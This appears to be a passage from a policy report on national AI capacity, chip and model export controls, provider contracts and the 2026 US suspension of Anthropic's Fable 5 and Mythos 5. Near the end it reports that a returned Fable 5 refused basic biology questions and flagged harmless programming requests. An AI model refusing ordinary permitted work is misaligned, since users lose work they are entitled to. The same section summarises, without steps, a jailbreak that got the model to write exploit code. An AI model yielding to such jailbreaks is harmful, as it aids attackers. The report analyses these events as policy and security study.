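Chinese companies can avoid some of these controls by renting chips abroad, which American rules generally allow, according to Epoch AI. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with close ties to China, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Chinese firms therefore have more computing power than their legally imported and domestically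 made chips provide, but the United States could cut off some of it by banning the rentals.

The right measure of control depends on the threat. The machines' location shows which government could seize them or cut their electricity. Identifying who could immediately end a customer's access requires knowing who operates the machines and whose laws that operator must obey.

### Two indices of national AI capacity

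CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) tracks what governments outside the United States and China are doing to reduce their dependence. A project qualifies if a government has formally committed to it, contributed something material and stated a strategic purpose. Where the budget is public, the government must have contributed at least $2 million for infrastructure, or $250,000 for a model or dataset. The computers in an infrastructure project must be in the country or its region, but they can be foreign-made and foreign-run.

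*Open Weights and Sovereign AI* reports an earlier count from the index of 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions. By August, the count had risen to 184 projects in 67 countries, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). More than three-fifths of these projects disclosed a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those had an American one, so American companies are involved in about half of all the projects. Nvidia supplies 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects.

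These percentages count a $2 million cluster and the Abu Dhabi cloud as one project each. Investment is far more concentrated than projects are. The UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed total, although that total mixes announced plans with actual spending. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner has risen from 31 to 37 per cent since April, but this probably overstates their independence. CNAS's rules treat the maker of a project's main hardware as a partner, but the entry for A.X K1, a South Korean model trained on up to 1,536 Nvidia processors, names only Korean partners.

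Rhodium Group compares China with what it calls the G7+, a bloc that includes the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It divides the technology into eight layers, from minerals to applications. Rhodium converts each product's market shares into scores from 0 to 4, averages these within product groups, then averages the group scores for each layer. By these scores, the G7+ dominates semiconductors and cloud infrastructure and has a slight edge in communications networks, while China dominates raw materials and connected devices and leads in energy. Rhodium calls AI models a tie, although every model that has advanced the frontier since 2023 was American.

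An average score across the parts of a chip supply chain can hide a shortage of one part that stops production. Rhodium estimates that in 2027 China could make enough processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, for between 1.2 million and more than 6 million of Huawei's AI accelerators. Each accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory. The United States has banned companies from selling this memory to China, and Chinese firms have not yet shown that they can mass-produce it. A high score for dies would raise China's average even if the memory shortage prevented it from making more accelerators.

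Rhodium's grouping also assumes that the allies act together, which tends to overstate US control. *Visions of Sovereign AI* (Mulani, 2026) rates 12 countries and blocs separately, and distinguishes a country's control over its AI from its ability to keep the AI running after a shock.

### What the shares imply about power

Clayton and colleagues' formula can turn these shares into an estimate of how much profit a firm would lose if the United States cut it off. Suppose the firm spends 2 per cent of its budget on the input. With the same returns to scale as before, the formula becomes

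power = 0.08 × [1/(σ−1)] × log[1/(1−ω)]

where σ is the elasticity of substitution and ω is the share of supply that the United States controls. For cloud services, the 71 per cent of AI compute that the five American companies own can stand in for ω. For accelerators, Nvidia's 80 per cent is too low, because the US government could also restrict sales by AMD, Google and other American designers. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, so 95 per cent is a reasonable guess for the American total.

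The table shows the resulting loss of profit. The values 1.78 and 6 are the ones Clayton and colleagues use for finance and for goods and other services, respectively.

| Elasticity (σ) | Cloud, 71% share | Accelerators, 80% share | Accelerators, 95% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 18% | 23% | 38% |
| 1.78 | 12% | 15% | 26% |
| 3 | 5% | 6% | 11% |
| 6 | 2% | 3% | 5% |

Raising the American share of accelerators from 80 to 95 per cent less than doubles the power, while lowering σ from 6 to 1.5 multiplies it by ten. We also can't tell which layer gives more power without knowing σ. For example, if σ were 1.78 for cloud services and 6 for accelerators, losing cloud services would cost the firm 12 per cent of its profit and losing accelerators would cost it 5 per cent, even though the American share of accelerators is higher.

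Neither of the published elasticities comes from the AI industry. The true elasticity probably varies between layers and between buyers. Rhodium notes that switching model providers is far easier than replacing hardware, partly because many companies already use several models. Huawei's leading system uses 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same amount of computing. That is a modest drawback in China, where many coal plants run at less than half their capacity, but a serious one where data centres are already waiting for power. Buyers who have written their software for Nvidia's chips will also find it harder to switch.

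For EUV lithography, where ω is 100 per cent, the logarithm is infinite and the model predicts that the user loses all its profit, whatever σ is. In practice, a chipmaker that loses access to new machines can keep using its old ones, so its losses depend on how long those machines last.

### Power held by other countries

China's strongest position is in minerals. It is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, according to Rhodium. In *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*, Ruberry (2026) reports that little more than 5 per cent of the equipment and materials supplied to American chipmakers comes from China, but that China has some 90 per cent of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors. China also produces about 79 per cent of the world's germanium, which goes into the optical fibre that AI data centres use in large amounts. It restricted germanium exports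 in 2023 after the United States limited its access to chips.

In October 2025 China announced a rule that would require a Chinese licence to trade a magnet between two foreign countries if as little as 0.1 per cent of it was dysprosium or terbium from China. Nearly all such magnets contain one of these metals, and China refines almost all of the world's supply. Rhodium doubts that China could enforce the rule widely, but thinks the threat of using it against selected companies might be enough.

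The Netherlands and Taiwan have stronger monopolies but less freedom to use them. The Dutch government can block ASML's exports but may have trouble allowing exports that Washington opposes. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would use American jurisdiction to make allies such as the Netherlands and Japan stop servicing certain chipmaking machines in China. *AI Hardware Boom Reshapes Global Trade as Taiwan Overtakes China* (Thailand Business News, 2026) reports that Taiwan now sells more goods to the United States than mainland China does. This trade gives Washington a strong reason to protect the island, but Taiwan would lose much of its income if it withheld chips. Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, so a disruption in Taiwan might not help Beijing.

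The Gulf states offer energy and capital, but their main attraction may be speed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre takes about 22 months from approval to operation in the UAE, compared with 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. In their financial model, a one-year delay costs an American data centre about $550 million of its $10 billion lifetime value, which is more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. The UAE ranks first among the ten countries they compare, but falls to sixth if a long war with Iran delays construction by a year and raises building and insurance costs. The Gulf's bargaining power is also limited because its data centres rely on American chips and because developers who find the terms too harsh can build in Texas.

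### Stockpiles, replacement times and willingness

Market shares leave out stockpiles, which can delay the effect of a supply cut-off for months or years. Huawei has been using its reserves of foreign high-bandwidth memory, so the American ban has not yet had its full effect. Epoch estimates that without foreign memory, Huawei's output of AI compute could fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028.

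Shares also do not measure how long a replacement would take. A rare-earth mine outside China takes about eight years to develop on average, according to the International Energy Agency. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) notes that new chip factories also take years and that demand already exceeds supply, so a buyer who loses one supplier may find the others sold out. Some replacement is already under way in China's market for chipmaking equipment. Foreign companies still have about three-quarters of that market, but sales by the five largest have shrunk by about 3 per cent a year since mid-2024, while those of the five largest Chinese suppliers have grown by 36 per cent.

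A share also doesn't measure whether a government is willing to use its power. China postponed its magnet rule for a year as part of a trade truce with the United States. The United States has been more willing to apply pressure. Huawei reportedly tried to sell small numbers of AI chips to the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia, but Rhodium says those efforts failed because of the threat of an American backlash.

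## Laws, contracts and technical standards that set the terms of access

A law or contract shows what a government or company is allowed to do to the people who depend on it, which often differs from what it will do. The United States wrote a worldwide licensing system for AI chips in January 2025 and never enforced it. In June 2026 it made Anthropic withdraw two models under export rules that no administration had applied to a model before.

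Governments can cut off access with an export ban, and providers can do so with a contract clause that lets them suspend accounts. Technical standards can also give a company the power to define how people work. Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, makes it hard for customers to leave Nvidia even when they are in no danger of losing access.

### Export controls on chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs most American export controls. In October 2022 it began requiring licences to send China the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. The first version of the rules covered a chip only if it both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia kept selling to China by offering chips with slower connections. A year later BIS dropped the connection test and relied mainly on total processing performance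 (TPP). TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, more than three times the main threshold of 4,800.

American export controls also apply to some chips made abroad. Under "foreign direct product" rules, a chip made in Taiwan can be subject to American law because the factory used American technology. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added more of these rules to limit production of advanced chips in places it considers a concern. It also restricted high-bandwidth memory and clarified its controls on software keys, the codes that let a customer run a program such as a chip design tool.

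The most ambitious rule came a month later, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) revised the chip controls and added a new one on the weights of certain advanced closed models. It sorted countries into three tiers:

- The United States and 18 allies could get advanced chips with few restrictions.
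- Most other countries, including EU members such as Poland and Portugal, had a national limit of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Some buyers could qualify for exceptions.
- China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained largely barred.

The control on weights applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, but open-weight models were exempt. Reaching 10²⁶ operations would take 30,000 H100s about three months if each ran at 40 per cent of its top speed, which is about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on 16-bit numbers.

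The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Officials received orders not to enforce the rule. Its text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, though it no longer reflected American policy. The bureau formally removed most of it, including the control on weights, in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

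Policy towards China has also gone back and forth. In January 2026 the bureau began to review licence applications for chips roughly as advanced as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of expecting to refuse them. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, point out that Beijing then discouraged Chinese AI companies from buying H200s, to steer demand towards Chinese chips. Washington's permission had less effect than it expected because Beijing did not want its companies to depend on American chips. In July, members of the US Congress tried to add three more China-focused controls to the annual defence bill, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

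### Controls on rented computing power

Until late 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent chips abroad that they could not legally import. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this to a January 2009 opinion in which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that its regulations did not cover providing cloud computing. The bureau reaffirmed that position in 2014.

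A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts these rentals by controlling the chips, rather than by treating the rentals as exports. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use its chips to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or an arms-embargoed country. That is about 760 H100s, a small cluster by the standards of frontier AI. The Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. Data centres that pool their computing power count as one, and a data centre that takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips can need a licence too. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

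The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters. A Thai company therefore needs a licence to equip a data centre in Bangkok that a qualifying American company could equip without one. This gives those countries a reason to let American companies own their data centres.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. The Treasury also runs American financial sanctions, so it now has a role in cutting off access to both finance and technology. Morrison Foerster expects objections to several parts of the rule, including the government's claims about whether earlier rentals were legal.

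### The dispute over remote use of a model

The bureau can require a licence for a particular export without writing a rule, by sending the company an "is informed" letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the requirement applies at once, with no public notice or comment, and that the bureau had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

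Export law can also apply to people inside the United States. The deemed-export rule treats giving controlled technology to a foreign person as an export to that person's home country, even if this happens in an office in San Francisco. The rule does not cover permanent residents. Companies that use a controlled model could break the rule by accident. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a foreign employee who never logs in to the model might still use a sales or coding tool that automatically sends requests to it.

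Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that a ban on foreign nationals bars most engineers at the leading American developers from using their own models, because up to 70 per cent of the developers' technical staff were born abroad. That probably overstates the effect, because many people born abroad have become citizens or permanent residents.

It is much less clear whether a person in Nairobi who types a question into a model in Virginia receives an export. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might be controlling. The weights fit the law best, but they never leave the provider's servers, so a control on them would not affect ordinary users. The model's answers might count, because the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which could include tools for cyberattacks. But most answers contain no such information, so the government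 could justify blocking every foreign user only by arguing that the provider's filters do not work. Finally, access itself might be an export, but the bureau had long held that access to hosted software was not one, as long as the foreign user could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would settle much of this in the government's favour. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location, if the commerce secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to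 national security or foreign policy. The secretary would have to keep congressional committees informed but would not need their approval.

The bill weakens the legal case for the June order, since the House would have had little reason to grant a power the bureau already had. But this doubt did not help Anthropic's customers, who lost access within hours, while a legal challenge would have taken far longer.

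Export law is weakest against open-weight models, but Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The First Amendment might also limit any attempt to require a license to publish model weights. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unsettled whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system anyway.

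### American review before release

An executive order of 2 June 2026 told federal agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based partly on a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Hogue-Spears stresses in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* that the order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

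The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary in name only. The strongest evidence for this view is the order to Anthropic, which showed developers what the government could do if they refused a request. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, although a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted".

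*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what outsiders still did not know in October about the AI review framework, including which models it covers and whether developers may share them with other governments. Sharing matters to allies that want to test a model before their hospitals or banks rely on it. Secrecy also favours large companies, because a small developer can hardly prepare for a test it has not seen. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the big developers have read the rules, while the administration largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

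### The programme to export American AI

The United States also wants other countries to use its technology. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program, which supports groups of companies that sell a complete package of chips, data centres, data systems, models, security and applications abroad. Chosen groups can get diplomatic help and federal loans or guarantees. Just Security reported that large American technology companies welcomed the administration's emphasis on promoting their products overseas.

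Such a package could make a government more dependent than buying the same parts separately, because the parts come ready to work together and a foreign replacement may not fit. Export controls still apply to everything in the package. But the order places conditions on sellers rather than buyers, so how easily a government can leave will depend largely on the contract it signs. A government that insists on owning its data and being able to run other companies' models would give up much less independence.

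### China's controls

China has reviewed AI services before release since 2023, under published requirements. A company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The rules do not apply to research or internal company tools. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, more than 700 models had completed the process by the end of 2025.

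The process imposes political censorship that American companies would reject, but Hogue-Spears argues that companies can at least plan for it. Ernie Bot became publicly available 16 days after the rules took effect. An American developer, by contrast, may learn from a phone call or a letter what the government wants.

These rules control what people in China can use. China has fewer published rules about what foreigners can use, though that may be changing. In April 2026 the state planning agency ordered the American company Meta to undo its roughly $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up. A few months later the Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to their most advanced models. China had already added recommendation algorithms to its list of technologies that need permission for export in 2020. But Hogue-Spears thinks China would be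 reluctant to end open releases, because they are its most successful way of winning users abroad.

### What providers' contracts allow

Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 and had no contractual remedy, according to *Sovereign by necessity*. Anthropic's standard commercial terms, as they stood in 2025, help explain why. They let the company suspend a customer if the law prohibits the service, if the customer breaks certain rules, or if one of Anthropic's own suppliers cuts it off. Anthropic promises reasonable efforts to give notice but accepts no liability for the customer's losses. A clinic that signs these terms therefore bears the risk that Anthropic will lose a cloud supplier, even if the clinic has no dealings with that supplier.

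The table compares standard terms and published policies from 2025. Large customers can negotiate better ones.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | For legal reasons, security risks, breaches or loss of a supplier | For legal reasons, security risks or breaches | For legal reasons, security risks or breaches |
| Excluded places | Any country not on its list, including China and Russia; also companies mostly owned from such places | Any country not on its list, including China and Russia | Any country not on its list for the Gemini programming interface, including China and Russia |
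| Notice before retiring a model | At least 60 days | Varies; three months for GPT-4.5 | Stable models on its cloud usually last about a year |
| Building competitors | Customers may not build competing products or train competing models | Customers may not use outputs to develop competing models | Customers may not use the Gemini interface to develop competing models |

The three companies' terms are so similar that switching between them gives little protection against a government order, although it does protect against a dispute with one company. Anthropic introduced an ownership test for access in September 2025, more than a year before its government wrote a similar test into the November 2026 chip rule.

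Model retirement probably affects more customers than suspension, since every hosted model is eventually withdrawn. A hospital that spent six months checking one model's answers may have only two months to check its successor. Greenberg Traurig advises customers to review data rules, promises to their own clients and sector regulations before they move work to another model, even one from the same company. Switching models can therefore take weeks of work in a regulated industry, even if changing the setting takes a minute.

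The bans on building competitors are harder to enforce, because a provider cannot easily tell what a customer does with a model's answers. They matter most to firms that want to depend less on the provider. A company may use a frontier model to improve its business, but generally may not use the model's answers to train a rival model to replace it.

Open-weight licences vary widely. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell it with almost no conditions. Meta's licence for Llama 4 gives people and companies based in the European Union no rights to its multimodal models, which process images as well as text. Meta could sue a company that ignores this restriction, but could not cut off its access to a model it had already downloaded.

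### The cost of leaving CUDA

CUDA, which Nvidia released in 2007, is a set of programming tools and libraries that lets software use Nvidia's processors for general calculations. Most AI developers use it through a framework such as PyTorch and rarely write CUDA code themselves. The framework translates an instruction like "multiply these two tables of numbers" into calls to Nvidia's libraries. These libraries run kernels, small programs that Nvidia's engineers have tuned to a particular chip.

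A developer who uses only common PyTorch operations may need to change very little to run a model on AMD's chips, because PyTorch can call AMD's libraries. A developer who has written custom kernels has to translate or rewrite them. AMD offers a tool that converts much of this code automatically, but code that runs correctly may still run slowly, since the chips differ in how they store and move data. Large training jobs also need new software for exchanging data between thousands of chips. Engineers then have to check that the model's answers are still as good, because small rounding differences can add up.

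There is little evidence on the total cost of leaving Nvidia's CUDA software, and it comes mostly from companies with unusual resources. The research firm SemiAnalysis spent five months comparing AMD's MI300X with Nvidia's chips in 2024. AMD's chip had better specifications, but software bugs made it hard to train models on it without help from AMD's engineers. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, run into persistent technical problems, and gone back to Nvidia for training while using Huawei's chips to run the model. Google trains its leading models on its own chips, and Anthropic uses chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia. Leaving CUDA is therefore possible for a company with hundreds of specialist engineers. The DeepSeek case suggests that running a finished model on another chip is much easier than training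 one.

In Clayton and colleagues' formula, σ is therefore low for a laboratory with years of custom code and higher for a company that runs standard models. It will probably rise as AI tools get better at translating code, which would weaken Nvidia's position even if its market share stayed the same.

CUDA's licence also protects Nvidia's position by forbidding users to reverse-engineer the output of Nvidia's tools to run it on other companies' chips. But CUDA's main strength is that many engineers know it and much software is built on it, so Nvidia benefits without having to threaten anyone. Marciniak notes that European competition authorities have identified poor interoperability and high switching costs as possible sources of lock-in across the AI industry.

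### Open protocols for AI agents

AI agents, models that carry out tasks by using other software, need a way to connect to it. Connecting ten AI applications to fifty tools might take 500 separate connectors if there is no common method. A shared protocol reduces that to 60 implementations, one for each application and tool.

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, an application requests a list of available actions from a tool's server and passes it to the model. When the model selects an action, such as looking up a patient's next appointment, the application sends the request to the server and returns the result to the model. The connector does not depend on which model the application uses, so a clinic can replace Claude with another model and keep its link to the appointment system. This makes it easier to change supplier, the opposite of CUDA's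 effect, although the clinic still has to test how well the new model uses the tool.

OpenAI and Google adopted MCP in 2025. That December, Anthropic gave the protocol to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the new body, and its eight top-tier members at launch were all American companies. The foundation's board controls the budget, while the protocol's maintainers, some of them Anthropic employees, decide on technical changes. Neither group can stop people from using the published version, and anyone unhappy with a change can copy the protocol and develop it separately. But the maintainers strongly influence what the next version makes easy, such as a particular way for an agent to prove whom it is acting for. Developers of a rival version would have to persuade the makers of thousands of tools to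 support it.

### International standards bodies

Formal standards take much longer to write and give governments more influence. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission jointly run the main international committee for AI. Each member country has one vote, so American companies' share of the world's computing power does not directly give the United States more votes. The committee's best-known standard, published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage the risks of its AI systems, and an auditor can certify that a company follows it.

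China has treated standards bodies as a way to gain influence. In 2024 its ministries set a goal to write more than 50 national and industry standards for AI by 2026 and help write more than 20 international ones. Chinese companies had earlier proposed standards for facial recognition at the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency whose standards many developing countries adopt as policy. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government accused Chinese companies of trying to shape such standards and promised to counter their influence. In early 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology started a programme for AI agent standards.

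Counting proposals is a poor way to judge who is winning, since a committee can approve a standard that hardly any company uses. MCP spread across the industry in about a year without a vote by any government. Formal standards matter most when a law refers to them. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows the official European standard for a legal requirement is presumed to meet that requirement. It may prove compliance in another way, but that is usually more expensive. The EU has too little AI compute to cut many countries off from AI, but it can influence how foreign companies build the systems they sell in the EU.

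## Case reports of AI access being cut off or restricted

The US government's order to Anthropic in June 2026 is the best-documented case of a government ending access to AI models already in use. In other cases since 2024, a government delayed a model's release, the Pentagon blacklisted a supplier, and technology companies cut off customers on their own initiative or because of sanctions.

### The order of June 2026

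Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to anyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use Anthropic's models to find and fix software flaws.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June. The letter barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and a second model without an export licence, even inside the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobeying, as reported in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic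 said it had about 90 minutes to comply (NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown*). Because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it disabled both models for everyone.

Two weeks of almost daily talks followed. In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, including their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) notes that the letter did not mention Fable 5, and that officials in allied countries were frustrated at having to wait for decisions in Washington. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July, after 19 days, and to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds soon afterwards.

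### Competing accounts of the cause

Anthropic and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, agree that the dispute began with a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that bypasses its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a report in which Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and supplies it with computing power.

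Sacks said the government told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the jailbreak, and that Amodei called the risk minor and refused to fix it. A White House official told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours" (Bracy, in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). In his letter, Lutnick gave a broader reason, the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation. He added that no other department had reviewed it, because a letter of this kind does not require such a review (S&P Global, 2026).

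Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. It later reported that every other model it tested could write the same exploit code, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own, much weaker Haiku 4.5. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. Nearly 80 security experts signed an open letter arguing that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good".

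If Anthropic's tests are right, withdrawing Fable 5 took very little away from attackers. Hoefer (2026) points out in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that this matters only if the government is trying to control what a model adds to the tools people already have. A government could instead control any model with a dangerous ability, because it cannot take the ability back once it has spread. The Commerce Department has not published a standard showing which approach it used.

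A third account comes from a press report, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). It cites one unnamed person who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials never raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak and the export controls.

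This report may refer to SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator. Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*, citing the Washington Post, reports that Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations that would get early access to Mythos, then added 50 more without promptly telling it. While checking the additions, the White House found a Korean operator that it suspected of links to China. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, citing Wired, reports that a few days before the order, the White House asked Anthropic to end SK Telecom's access, and that Anthropic did so immediately. SK Telecom denies having ties to China. It had seven employees in China and earned about $1.9 million there in 2024, although other companies in its parent group have large Chinese businesses.

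In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman mentions another theory, that the administration was continuing an earlier quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Sacks denied this, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. These explanations could all be true, since officials who already distrusted Anthropic might have reacted more strongly to a jailbreak. The public evidence does not show how much each mattered.

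### What customers lost

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, so they would have lost access even if Anthropic had been able to sort users by nationality. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) quotes Legion's claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential".

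Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, lost access to the two models while evaluating them (TNW's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026)). Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that British hospitals had been piloting the model that became unavailable. In India, Ashish Tandon, who runs the security company Indusface, told NDTV that teams lost access overnight and found that a foreign government's decision "had become their outage".

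Most of these claims come from people with a reason to emphasise the damage. Legion wanted a court to suspend the order, and Indusface sells protection against digital risks. None of them put a figure on their losses. Fable 5 had been on the market for only three days, so hardly anyone could have rebuilt their work around it. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available, as did its competitors' models. In Clayton and colleagues' terms, most customers had a good outside option, so they lost only the difference between the newest model and the next best.

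Legion argued that it could never regain the competitive ground it lost during the suspension, although its competitors had lost Fable 5 as well. The order would have hurt Legion more if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, because rivals with only American staff could have kept using the model. Better identity checks would therefore make this kind of order more selective and less harmful to the United States, which in June had to cut off its own companies to keep the model from foreigners.

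Fable 5 was more restricted when it returned. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also flagged harmless programming requests more often, and Anthropic passed these to Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints that Fable 5 now refused basic biology questions too. Customers could not go back to the June version, although they could have if they had downloaded the model.

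### What Anthropic conceded

The government asked nothing of the hospitals, developers and researchers abroad who lost access. Its demands were for Anthropic. By Sacks's account, officials wanted the jailbreak fixed or Fable 5 withdrawn. By the end of the talks, Anthropic had agreed to much more than a new classifier. It promised to

- give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, and staff to help test them
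- report serious jailbreaks quickly
- share its reports on misuse before publishing them
- set aside a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research.

Some of these promises extended work Anthropic was already doing with the government, so the order did not cause all of them. The company also had other reasons to settle. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would worry about a government that could turn off its products (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

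The order also let the government threaten other developers. At the July hearing, a congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the process in the president's June executive order.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

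OpenAI had already agreed to a restriction without an order. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, it limited the release of GPT-5.6, at the government's request, to "a small group of trusted partners" (OpenAI, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts their number at about 20. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI shared customers' names with the government, which gave feedback on them.

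OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary but objected to making it permanent because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. Commerce Department testers examined the model while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On 7 July, OpenAI announced that it would release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July.

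No customer lost a model they had been using, so the delay did far less harm than the order to Anthropic. But the delay may be better evidence of the government's power, because OpenAI accepted a release plan it disliked and the government did not have to issue anything a customer could challenge in court.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). President Trump told federal agencies to stop working with the company, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk in letters dated 3 March. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) describes this as the first such designation of an American company.

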